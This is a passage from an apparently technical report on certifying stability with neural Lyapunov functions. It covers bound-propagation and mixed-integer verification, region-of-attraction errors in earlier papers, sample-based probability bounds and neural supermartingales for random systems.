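In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang and colleagues also slightly relaxed the conditions for the balancing robot and a ducted fan (a hovering aircraft model with six state variables) to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Those runs therefore did not prove the original conditions.

### Building positivity into the network

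The decrease condition is the only one that involves the dynamics. One can build the other two, V(0) = 0 and V > 0 elsewhere, into the formula for V. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁

where φ is now the network for V, ε is a small positive constant, R is a matrix that training adjusts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. At 0 both terms vanish. Everywhere else the second term is positive, because εI + RᵀR never sends a non-zero x to zero. The verifier then has only the decrease condition left to check.

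Ledesma Martin and Pauli test a stricter design called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

Here G is a network built so that the distance between any two outputs is between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. V(x) therefore lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². A proof of exponential stability requires these bounds and a decrease in V by a fixed fraction.

On the pendulum, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network passed verification at the first attempt in all five runs. Its certified region had an average area of 132, out of 576 for the training square, compared with 40 for an ordinary network and 60 for a plain quadratic xᵀPx. For a vehicle following a circular path, however, the quadratic did best once Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended the check beyond the training square. Its certified area averaged 56, against 24 for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, so a network's greater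 flexibility does not always give a larger certified region.

### Proving the decrease condition

SMT solvers slow down quickly as the network and the dynamics become more complicated. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming instead. They divide the region into cells and use an optimiser to find the largest value of V(f(x)) − V(x) in each one. Their networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either on or off, so a single yes-or-no variable describes it exactly. The dynamics can't be described exactly in this way, so they replace them with linear upper and lower bounds. These bounds can raise the computed maximum but not lower it, so if it is still negative, V decreases at every step that starts in the cell.

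Bound propagation does without the yes-or-no variables too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses it. The task is to prove that

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x))

is positive throughout a box. The verifier breaks F into elementary operations and encloses each one between two linear functions. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, for example,

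αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting such bounds backwards, from the output of F to its input, gives a linear function of x that lies below F throughout the box. The smallest value of a linear function on a box is at a corner and is easy to compute. If it is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each part, because linear bounds fit more tightly on smaller boxes. This is branch-and-bound.

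A small case shows both parts at work. Let f(x) = x/2 and V(x) = x², so F(x) = x² − x²/4, and take the interval from 1 to 4. The simplest bound treats the two terms separately. The first is at least 1 and the second at most 4, so F is at least −3, which proves nothing. Linear bounds do better. On this interval x² lies above its tangent at the midpoint, 5x − 6.25, and below the chord between the endpoints, 5x − 4. Therefore

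F(x) ≥ (5x − 6.25) − (5x − 4)/4 = 3.75x − 5.25,

which is at least −1.5. That is still inconclusive, so we cut the interval at 2.5 and repeat:

| Interval | Lower bound, terms separately | Lower bound, linear | True minimum of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 2.5 | −0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 2.25 | 4.13 | 4.69 |

Both linear bounds are now positive, so V falls at every x from 1 to 4. Bounding the terms separately still fails on the left half, because that method does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

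The same example shows why verification is difficult near the target. Since F(0) = 0, F has no positive lower bound on any interval that contains 0. Dividing an interval's endpoints by 10 divides the bounds on F by 100, so the calculation also works from 0.1 to 0.25 and from 0.01 to 0.025, but no finite number of such intervals reaches 0. The tutorial's sample code instead allows a tolerance by accepting V(f(x)) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶, which guarantees a decrease only at states where V is at least 10⁻⁵.

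α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient search for violations from many starting states at once. If it finds none, it tries the linear bounds on the whole box, and splits the box into smaller ones only if those bounds are inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence against V.

In continuous time the verifier has to bound V̇, the product of the gradient of V and the dynamics, and linear bounds on products tend to be loose. Hyperlyve avoids part of this problem by listing all of the finitely many flat-sided regions on which a ReLU network is linear. In each region it checks that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The gradient of V is constant there, so only the dynamics need bounding. Yarbrough and colleagues could therefore shrink the excluded zone around the target to 10⁻⁶,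 compared with about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil. They also prove that verifying such a network is co-NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Certifying a sublevel set inside a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check conditions over boxes, but convergence is guaranteed on a sublevel set of V, which can have any shape. One approach is to prove that V decreases throughout a box and then take the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box is stricter than necessary, because it includes corners that the sublevel set never reaches. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller this way for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a gradient search could always find violations.

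Their theorem asks for less. Let V be continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Choose a closed box B around the target, a fraction κ between 0 and 1 and a level ρ > 0. Suppose that every x in B satisfies at least one of these:

- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x) is in B,
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

Then the set S of states in B with V(x) < ρ is invariant, and every trajectory that starts in S converges to the target.

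A state in S has V below ρ, so it must satisfy the first condition. The next state is then in B and has a value of V no higher than before, so it is in S too. The same argument applies at every later step, so V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)ᵗ and the state must approach the target. The "or" makes verification easier, because the verifier only has to prove one of the two conditions throughout each small box. To find the largest ρ that works, Yang and colleagues repeatedly halve the gap between a level that passes and one that fails.

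The paper's example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) on a square, used in the first section, comes from the two-dimensional integrator x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) with the controller u = −x. With V = x₁² + x₂² and κ = 0.1, each step gives V(0.9x) = 0.81V(x), which is below 0.9V(x) away from the target, and the next state is always in the square. V is 2 at the corners, so any ρ above 2 certifies the whole square. The older approach certifies only the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square. The difference grows with the number of coordinates, and with eight, the unit ball fills only 1.6% of the cube.

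### Errors in earlier certificates

Yang and colleagues also found that earlier papers could get the region of attraction wrong. Those papers used the largest sublevel set inside the box, but in discrete time this set may not be invariant. A state can jump over the edge of the box to a place where nobody has checked V and where V may happen to be low. Yang and colleagues include *Neural Lyapunov Control* among these papers, but the criticism doesn't apply to it because its systems run in continuous time. A continuous trajectory would have to cross the edge of the box to leave, and V is too high there for it to do so.

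Ledesma Martin and Pauli fix the discrete-time problem differently. They take a larger box that contains every possible next state and find c*, the minimum of V over the part of it outside the original box. They then certify only a set where V is below some c < c*. A state in this set cannot jump out of the original box, because V would have to rise to at least c*.

The other error was in software. A 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues on discrete-time neural Lyapunov control reported a certificate for a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. They meant to check every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, including all those where the aircraft was nearly level.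 The skipped states made up 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the cube in which every coordinate is between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues found that the corrected version could not finish training on this aircraft.

The distinction between the box and the region of attraction still matters for newer results. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified when V falls throughout it. One of their boxes is the square from −10 to 10 for the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y. The trajectory from (1, 10), followed in the previous section, leaves this square almost at once. It converges, but checking V only on the square cannot prove that.

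### How far verification reaches

These are some of the larger results from 2024 to 2026, with the times as reported on different computers:

| System | State variables | Result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, sensor reads only the angle | 4 | Region of attraction | 94 seconds | Yang and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | Region of attraction | 1.1 hours | Yang and colleagues |
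| Planar quadrotor, lidar readings | 8 | Region of attraction | 8.9 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Cart and pole, continuous time | 4 | Convergence to a small set | 21 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Planar quadrotor, continuous time | 6 | Invariance of one set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Two-link robot arm, continuous time | 4 | Decrease on a box | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
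| Epidemic on a network, continuous time | 10 | Decrease on a box | 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |

The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The epidemic model has quadratic dynamics and no controller, and its V had only 107 linear regions. The robot arm has fewer than half as many variables, but it has a neural controller and much more complicated dynamics. Its V had 3,010 regions and took about 40 times as long. Showing that V decreases on a box also proves more for the epidemic model than it usually does. Under the model, infection levels that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range, so no trajectory can leave the box defined by those limits.

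Ten variables are still a lot for most methods. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* also has a ten-variable example, but tests it only numerically. It describes formal verification in high dimensions as still challenging for both dReal and α,β-CROWN. On small systems, bound propagation has made verification much faster. In the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, took 3 to 4 seconds on each of six problems with two state variables, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours.

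The pendulum and lidar results use output feedback, meaning the controller receives only sensor readings. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from those readings. V is a function of both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. For the lidar drone, the variables are height, tilt, their rates of change, and the estimation error in each. The drone's certified set lies in a small box where the height is within 10 centimetres of its target and the tilt is within 36 degrees. V is quadratic in both results and in the full-state quadrotor result, so the paper's most demanding certificates use neural networks for the controller and observer but not for the Lyapunov function.

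**Training by Zubov's equation.** An ordinary Lyapunov function often certifies much less than the true region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that captures exactly the true region. W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region and tends to 1 at its edge. It also satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive away from the target. For ẋ = −x + x³, the function W = x² works. Its rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²), so Ψ = 2x², and W reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the edges of the true region.

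Li and colleagues train a network to satisfy Zubov's equation. They draw some samples from inside the current estimate of the region and others from where W is close to 1. For the cart and pole, uniform samples would rarely land inside the region, because the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. They also expand the box during training to include the states that converging trajectories visit. The trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so the verifier still has to check the decrease condition.

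The certified region for the cart and pole was about 330 times larger than the best earlier one. For systems with six variables, the paper reports regions up to 150,000 times larger, but the only evidence for them is that a gradient search found no violation. For a drone moving in three dimensions, with 12 variables, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer gradient searches could often still find states that violated the conditions.

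**Certified training** divides the region into boxes, uses the verifier to compute a lower bound on F in each, and adds a penalty wherever the bound is negative. The bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty. Each bound holds throughout its box, so if the boxes cover the region, a zero penalty means that F is nonnegative at every state in it. A Lyapunov risk of zero doesn't guarantee this, because that risk penalises violations only at single states. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, certified training made a network for the planar quadrotor five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

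### Known dynamics, a bounded region and a fixed controller

All of these proofs take the dynamics f as given. The verifier needs f as a formula or a network because it has to bound f at states the system has never visited. Even for a well-understood machine, f is a model. Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace the pendulum's differential equation with steps of 0.05 seconds, and their certificate applies to the stepped version. A stepped version can behave differently from the original equation. Solutions of ẋ = −x converge to 0, but an Euler step of 2.5 time units multiplies x by −1.5, so repeated steps diverge.

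A certificate can allow for some error in the model if the error has a known bound. The tutorial considers a next state f(x, w) that also depends on a disturbance w. Suppose that whenever V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state is still in the box and

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν

for every allowed disturbance. If ν is at most κρ, then the right-hand side is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so V never rises above ρ. The state stays in the certified set, but it need not converge to the target. When nobody knows the dynamics, a certificate also needs a bound on how far the data could be from the truth, and for random dynamics researchers train neural supermartingales instead.

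The region must be bounded because branch-and-bound can divide only a bounded box into finitely many small boxes. The proof does not cover states outside the region, even if the controller behaves well there in simulation.

The controller has to stay fixed as well, since its weights are part of f. After any further training, V may still be a valid Lyapunov function, but the verifier has to check it again, which can take up to another nine hours for the lidar drone.

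## What can be concluded from sampled behaviour alone?

Every proof in the previous section needed the dynamics f as a formula or a network. Often neither is available, and the only evidence is recorded trajectories from a robot, an industrial plant or a complicated simulator. A single violation in the recordings refutes a candidate V. If there are no violations, the recordings support a claim about how often violations occur, but a claim about every state needs additional knowledge.

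### Counting trajectories

Suppose V is fixed, and we run the system from 300 starting states drawn independently from some distribution. V falls at every step of all 300 runs. If 1% or more of trajectories contained a violation, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So, with 95% confidence, the violation rate is below about 1%. In general, n runs without a violation bound the rate at about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires 3 million such runs.

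Violations should be counted by whole trajectory, not by step. Suppose V fails to fall at 1% of steps and each run lasts 1,000 steps. The share of runs with a violation could be as low as 1%, if those runs violate the condition at every step, or as high as 100%, if every run has ten violations. The union bound adds up the chances of a violation at each step, which gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This is useless as a bound on a probability because it is above 1. For the union bound to give 1%, the per-step rate would have to be one in 100,000.

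The 300 runs must also be new, because a learned V can pass on its training runs and fail elsewhere.

### A bound for a learned V

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, work out how much to allow for this. Their system is ẋ = f(x) with f unknown, and the training program sees n trajectories whose starting states come independently from one distribution. For a trajectory that starts at ξ, they measure the worst violation over the whole run:

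h(ξ, V) = largest value over t of [V̇(x(t)) + a(V(x(t)))]

Here a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0, such as a multiple of V. If h is at most 0, V falls at the required rate throughout the run. Training has to do slightly better than this and find a V with h ≤ −γ on every training trajectory, for some margin γ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the chance that a new trajectory has h > 0 is at most

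C · [k log³n / (γ²n) + log(log(B/γ)/δ) / n]

where k is the number of parameters in V, B is a bound on the size of h, and C collects the remaining constants. Apart from the logarithms, the error shrinks like k/n.

The margin lets the proof cover infinitely many possible functions V. Two functions with nearly the same parameters have nearly the same h, and a difference in h smaller than γ can't turn a pass into a violation, so the proof can treat them roughly as one function. The number of distinguishable functions grows exponentially with k, and its logarithm gives the term proportional to k.

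The margin γ can also make the formula's first term very large. V̇ and a(V) both approach zero near the target, so a trajectory that gets close to it allows only a tiny γ. If V shrinks by a factor of 1,000 during a run, γ may have to shrink by about as much, which makes the first term a million times larger. The formula is useful for showing how the error depends on n and k, but Boffi and colleagues get their actual error rates from test runs.

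One test used a simulated four-legged robot that receives a random push and has to return to standing. V was trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on 10,000 new ones. A trajectory counted as a failure if V violated the decrease condition at any of 199 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11% at 99% confidence. When a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories was held back for validation instead, the bound was 1.99%.

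An upper bound of 1.11% corresponds to roughly 80 failures in 10,000 runs. Each failed run contains a counterexample to V, whether or not the robot fell over. Boffi and colleagues call such functions learned certificates, but in this report's terms, this V is a refuted candidate with a low violation rate.

### Other starting states and other controllers

The bound applies to a starting state drawn at random from the training distribution. It does not identify any particular state, or any region, as safe. Suppose starting states are uniform between 0 and 1, and

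f(x) = x/2 if x ≤ 0.995, and f(x) = x otherwise.

The candidate V = |x| fails the Lyapunov condition at 0.5% of starting states. A test of 300 random runs has a 22% chance of missing all of these states. We could then correctly conclude that the violation rate is below 1%, but not that every run converges to 0, because a system that starts at 0.998 stays there forever.

If the system later starts only in the top 0.5% of the range, the violation rate rises from 0.5% to 100%. In general, if the new distribution makes no set of states more than c times as likely as before, the violation rate is at most c times the old one. In this example, c is 200. If the new distribution includes states that the old one never produced, there is no such c, and the old runs give no bound.

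Changing the controller or the machine itself invalidates the bound even if the starting states stay the same, because those states then lead to different trajectories. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) trained V on 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum, requiring V to decrease at a rate of at least 0.4V. When they increased the pendulum's mass and length by 10%, V met this requirement on none of the 1,000 test trajectories, even though the altered pendulum still comes to rest.

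Using V to choose control actions is another change of this kind. Boffi and colleagues learned a V from an undisturbed pendulum and used it to build an adaptive controller. In simulation, the controller kept a disturbed pendulum near its target, but their probability bound doesn't cover those runs.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train against disturbances. They define the violation as its worst value over every trajectory that could result from a bounded push or from an error in f of at most ε‖x‖. The number of training trajectories needed stays of the same order if neighbouring trajectories of the undisturbed system converge exponentially and the error in f is too small to overcome that convergence. For example, adding εx to ẋ = −ρx makes the system unstable once ε exceeds ρ. With persistent pushes, V can prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

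In tests, a V trained in this way met the requirement on every trajectory of the altered pendulum. The theorem does not guarantee this, because the training program only approximated the worst disturbances. This robustness matters because large samples usually come from simulators, and the resulting bound then applies to the simulator rather than the real system. Zhang and colleagues estimate that getting the failure rate below 1% in a high-dimensional system takes tens of thousands of trajectories.

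### From samples to every state

To extend a result from sampled states to the states between them, we need a limit on how much the dynamics f can change over a given distance. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (Tacchi, Lian and Jones, 2024) calls this limit side information. Its main example is a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits the ratio of the change in f to the change in the state x.

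Suppose a system has one variable and Lipschitz constant L = 3, and we observe a velocity of −1 at x = 1. The velocity at any x is at most −1 + 3|x − 1|, which is negative for x between 2/3 and 4/3. So V = x² decreases throughout that interval for every system consistent with the observation and L. Tacchi and colleagues extend this idea to several variables by looking for a piecewise-linear V that decreases for every velocity consistent with the data.

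As with the verifier's intervals in the previous section, each sample covers a smaller region the closer it is to the target, and no finite number of samples can cover everything up to the target. Tacchi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that we already know some neighbourhood of the target from which the system converges.

The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Placing one sample in each cell of side 0.1 in a cube of side 2 takes 400 samples in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about 10²⁶ in twenty. At a billion checks per second, the twenty-dimensional case would take about 3 billion years.

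Random trajectories don't avoid this growth. Boffi and colleagues prove a result for all states under *incremental stability*, which means that trajectories starting close together stay close together. If violating starting states fill at most 1% of the volume, they can't contain a ball with more than 1% of the volume, so every starting state away from the edge of the region has a violation-free one within that ball's radius. The two trajectories stay close, so V changes at nearly the same rate along both. V therefore falls everywhere outside some ball around the target.

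In twenty dimensions, though, a ball with 1% of the volume is not small:

| Coordinates | Grid points at spacing 0.1 | Radius of a ball with 1% of the unit ball's volume | Trajectories per parameter of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.10 | 10⁴ |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.46 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 0.79 | 10⁴⁰ |

The last column gives the order of magnitude of the sample size needed to shrink the excluded ball around the target to a radius of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Boffi and colleagues note that exponential growth is unavoidable without more structure. Assuming incremental stability also means assuming much of what we want to prove. The target is a trajectory that never moves, so the assumption implies that any trajectory starting near the target stays near it.

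**A known Lipschitz constant.** Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, combine samples with a verifier. They fit a network φ to the unknown dynamics. Let K and K′ be Lipschitz constants for f and φ, let s be the largest distance from any state and control input to the nearest sample, and let e be the largest error of φ at a sample. Then the error of φ is everywhere at most

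(K + K′)s + e.

If M is an upper bound on the size of V's gradient, replacing φ with the real system changes V̇ by at most M times this error. The verifier therefore has to prove that V̇ is below zero by more than that amount when the system follows φ.

For a vehicle that follows a path, Zhou and colleagues report K < 45, K′ = 108, s = 0.0001, e = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error of φ is then at most 153 × 0.0001 + 0.007 = 0.0223, which can change V̇ by at most 0.099. The verifier proved that V̇ is below −0.1, so V also falls for the real system, though the margin is only about 0.001. The proof leaves out a small ball around the target, where Zhou and colleagues assume that they know the linear approximation.

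The weak point is the reported value of s, because the inequality may fail if s is larger. The example covers states within 0.8 of the target and inputs between −5 and 5. Based on volume alone, at least 4.8 trillion samples are needed to have one within 0.0001 of every such combination. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples for an oscillator with two variables and no input.

Samples can't establish K either. The steepest slope between samples is only a lower limit on K, because f could be steeper somewhere in between. Zhou and colleagues calculated K from the true equations, which a user with an unknown system would not have. They also checked the V from each of their three examples against those equations, and all three were valid.

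Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, need far fewer samples because they assume the form of the dynamics is known. They write the dynamics as ẋ = AZ(x, u), where u is the control input, Z is a known list of functions and only the matrix A is unknown. For the chaotic Lorenz system, Z has six entries: the three state variables, the control input and two products of state variables. Six exact measurements determine A if the corresponding values of Z are linearly independent. Hu and colleagues used 300. Once A is known, the solver dReal can check V as in the previous section.

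Here the result extends to unseen states because of the system's assumed form, not because the samples are dense. The list of functions in that form may include some that the system doesn't use, but it must include every function the system does use. If the real machine has a drag term missing from the list, the proof doesn't apply to that machine.

When measurements are noisy, many matrices fit the data. If the noise has a known bound, Hu and colleagues require V to fall for every matrix consistent with the data and that bound. They certified a controller for an inverted pendulum from 50 samples whose measured rates of change were off by up to 0.01. Adding samples made certification harder, because their method uses a single bound on the total noise, and that bound grows with the number of samples.

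One step of this proof still relies on sampling. Close to the upright position, Hu and colleagues use a separate quadratic function and need a bound on the curvature of the dynamics. They use the largest curvature found at a dense set of sample points as the bound, but the curvature may be higher between those points. In the pendulum example, the calculation covers a ball of radius 0.21 and the proof needs only 0.05, so the proof would fail only if the sampled maximum were about four times too low.

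### A stable model of an unstable system

A different approach is to learn a model that is guaranteed to be stable. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, train a model, a controller and V together. Wherever the model's predicted velocity would make V fall too slowly, they correct the velocity by the smallest amount that restores the required rate. The corrected model is stable under its controller even if all the networks are untrained, with random weights, so its stability is no evidence about the real system.

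Jena, Li and Xie (2025), in *LILAD*, apply a similar correction to systems whose parameters vary. Two transformer networks read a short list of states and next states from a new system. One predicts the next state G(x), and the other calculates V. If V(G(x)) is above βV(x), for a chosen β < 1, a search finds a factor γ between 0 and 1 with

V(γG(x)) = βV(x),

and γG(x) becomes the prediction. V therefore falls at every step that the model predicts, including for systems unlike those in training.

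Suppose the real system is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), which is unstable, and G has learned it perfectly. With V = x² and β = 0.9, the correction factor is 0.862, so the corrected model predicts 0.949x. This model is stable, but it no longer matches the real system. Starting from 0.01, the model is at about 0.0007 after 50 steps, while the real system is at 1.17.

Jena and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that every real system is already globally exponentially stable. Their method therefore can't be used to test whether a system is stable, but it can improve predictions for a stable one. On a heat-flow model with 100 variables, the average prediction error was 0.06, compared with 6.35 for a similar network without the stability constraint. These averages come from 20 trajectories and don't prove that the learned V decreases along every real trajectory.

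Min and colleagues do give a condition under which their controller works on the real system. Suppose the model requires V̇ ≤ −αV, and V(x) is at least c‖x‖². With the other symbols as in Zhou and colleagues' bound, and M now bounding the gradient of V outside a ball of radius r, the condition is

(K + K′)s + e < αcr²/M.

If it holds, the real system comes within r of the target. With α = 1 and c = 0.5, values used in Min and colleagues' experiments, the total error must be below 0.005/M for r = 0.1. Halving r cuts the permitted error to a quarter or less. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the system comes within r of the target at some time, and it may move away again.

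## What replaces steady decrease when the system is random?

So far the present state has determined the next one, apart from disturbances of limited size. But a language model samples its output, so an agent that runs on one can move from the same state to many different next states, as can a drone in gusty wind. Such systems often have no useful function V that is guaranteed to fall at every step. The theory instead requires V to fall on average over the possible next states from the present one.

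Noise also changes the target, which is usually a region rather than a single point. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained a controller that brought a two-variable system to a single point. When noise was added, the system no longer settled at a point under the same controller.

### A fall in expected value

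The Foster–Lyapunov condition is named partly after Gordon Foster, who in 1953 studied Markov chains, random systems whose next state depends only on the present one. It requires a function V that is never negative and a fixed amount ε > 0 such that, from every state x outside the target set,

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε.

E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given that". If the condition holds, the system reaches the target with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most V(x(0))/ε.

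To derive this bound, let T be the arrival time, and freeze V when the system arrives. At step t, the expected value of V falls by at least ε times P(T > t), the probability that the system has not arrived yet. After n steps,

0 ≤ E[V] ≤ V(x(0)) − ε · [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n−1)].

The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(x(0))/ε for every n. As n grows, the sum approaches the expected value of T, because a run that takes k steps counts once in each of the first k terms.

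A walk on the whole numbers steps down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4 until it reaches 0. With V(x) = x, the expected change is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 at every state above 0, so the expected time to reach 0 from 10 is at most 10/0.2 = 50 steps. The bound is exact in this case because the expected decrease is exactly 0.2 per step and V is 0 on arrival. On average, a run from 10 has 30 steps down and 20 up, so V rises on 40% of steps. Run lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 steps.

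Lechner and colleagues also bound the probability of taking t steps or more to arrive. The simplest bound is V(x(0))/(εt), which gives 10% for the walk at 500 steps. If V can't change by more than c in one step, a second bound shrinks exponentially with t and gives 0.4% at 500 steps. Their theorem as printed limits the change in the state to c, rather than the change in V, which is not enough. Under that condition, multiplying V and ε by a large constant would lower the walk's bound to about e⁻²⁰⁰ without changing the walk.

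Any bound on time requires the fixed amount ε. If the walk steps up and down with equal probability, the expected value of V never rises and the walk still reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time to reach it is infinite.

The condition does not restrict what happens inside the target. If the walk continues from 0 and moves to 1 with probability 0.4, it will leave the target repeatedly, taking 5 steps on average to return from 1 each time. Lechner and colleagues assume that no disturbance can push the system out of the target, so a system that reaches the target stays there.

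### The chance of ever exceeding a level

In a deterministic system, a state that starts in a suitable sublevel set of V stays there. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) explains that noise can push the state out. For example, the walk that starts at 10 has a 40% chance of leaving the set x ≤ 10 on its first step. But we can still bound the probability that V ever gets very high.

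The tool for this is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its present value. A function V that meets the Foster–Lyapunov condition becomes a supermartingale along each run if we freeze it on arrival. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a supermartingale M is never negative, then for every λ > 0,

P(M ever reaches λ or more) ≤ E[M(0)]/λ.

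The proof stops M the first time it reaches λ. Stopping does not raise the expected value of M, so it stays at most E[M(0)]. M is at least λ in every stopped run, so the probability of having stopped is at most E[M(0)]/λ. This bound does not depend on the length of the run, so it covers all future time.

How useful the bound is depends on the choice of M. For the walk, M = x gives a chance of at most 10/40, or 25%, of ever reaching 40 from 10. But M = 1.5ˣ is also a supermartingale, because its expected next value is

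0.6 · 1.5ˣ⁻¹ + 0.4 · 1.5ˣ⁺¹ = 0.4 · 1.5ˣ + 0.6 · 1.5ˣ = 1.5ˣ.

Ville's inequality now gives an upper bound of 1.5¹⁰/1.5⁴⁰, about 5.2 in a million, and the true probability is 5.1 in a million. But the second function gives no arrival time, because its expected value does not fall.

Žikelić and colleagues combine the two kinds of bound in a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. It proves that, with probability at least p, a system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe set. V must meet four conditions:

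- V is never negative,
- V is at most 1 at every starting state,
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state,
- V falls by at least ε in expectation from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V has to reach 10 before the system can be unsafe. By the arrival-time argument, a run eventually reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 10, with probability 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it reaches such a state is at most 0.1. The method can't prove that a system avoids an unsafe set with probability 1, because the required level of V would be infinite.

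### Averages across runs

It is easy to mistake a falling average across many runs for the Foster–Lyapunov condition. Suppose a system steps down by 1 from any whole number between 1 and 100, stays at 0 once there, and steps up by 1 from any number above 100. We start 95 runs at 50 and five at 101. With V(x) = x, the mean change over each of the first 50 steps is

(95 · (−1) + 5 · (+1))/100 = −0.9.

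After 50 steps, 95 runs have arrived, while the other five are at 151 and never return. The mean of V still falls from 52.55 to 7.55 over those steps, so putting these averages into the arrival-time formula wrongly gives an expected arrival within about 58 steps.

The proof of the arrival-time bound needs V to fall in expectation from every state a run reaches. The pooled mean instead weights each state by the number of runs there. Starting another thousand runs at 50 would bring the mean closer to −1 but would not change what happens to runs above 100. A larger sample estimates the pooled mean more precisely, but it doesn't make that mean show whether V falls in expectation from each state.

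Averaging the changes in V along a single run can mislead in the same way. The changes add up to V's last value minus its first, so their average is negative in any run where V ends lower than it began. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide a failure, using a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and moves in steps of 0.01, forward with probability 3/4 and backward with probability 1/4. If V is the distance, it falls by 0.005 per step on average.

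A hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slipping more likely. At the steepest setting, the robot always slips at distance 5, so it never gets past that point. It hovers around 6.33, where it is equally likely to move forward or backward. The average change since the start stays negative however long the robot is stuck there. Giacobbe and colleagues likewise found in two benchmarks, a building and a system of tanks, that the condition held on average along the trajectory but failed in some regions.

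A rising average can be just as misleading. Suppose each step multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.6 with equal probability. The mean grows by 5% per step, so after 100 steps it is about 130 times its starting value. But a typical run, with 50 multiplications of each kind, shrinks to about 0.000014 of its starting value, and x tends to zero with probability 1. V = x fails the test, but V = √x passes because its expected value falls by 1.4% per step.

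### Training and verifying neural supermartingales

Lechner and colleagues train a network as V with the same learner-verifier loop that works for deterministic systems. The Foster-Lyapunov condition is in one way easier for a network to meet than the deterministic one, because V does not have to be zero on the target. If V is negative somewhere in a bounded region, adding a large enough constant makes it nonnegative there, but this also raises the bound on arrival time.

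The new difficulty is computing the expected value, because there is generally no formula for the average of a neural network over random noise. During training, the learner estimates it from sampled next states. A proof needs a guaranteed upper bound, so the verifier

1. cuts the range of the noise into cells,
2. finds an upper bound on V at the next state for all noise values in each cell,
3. multiplies each bound by the cell's probability and adds up the results.

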